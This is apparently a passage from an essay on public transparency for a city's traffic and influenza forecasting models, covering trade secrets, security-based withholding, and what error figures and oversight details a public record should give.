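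Suppliers can reasonably ask to keep their code and model weights secret, and the AI Act protects trade secrets when responsibility passes from one provider to another. They have a much weaker case for withholding error figures, because a monthly average error on a city's main roads reveals almost nothing about how a model works. A supplier who objects to publishing that figure may be more worried about how its model compares with a simple baseline.

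Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Exact detector locations and the rules for filtering out suspicious phones could help someone feed false data to the system. The city could give those details to an independent auditor in confidence and publish only the audit results. It could do the same with a weakness that the supplier has not yet fixed, but it should set a date for disclosing the weakness so that security does not become a permanent excuse.

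A modest public record would give the model's error and the baseline's error for each horizon, with rush hours shown separately. It would also list each change of model version and each time the city switched to its fallback. For an influenza forecast, it would report the weighted interval score (WIS), the baseline's score and the coverage of the intervals after each season. The record should also name the official with the authority to stop using the model, so that residents and councillors know whom to ask when the figures get worse.
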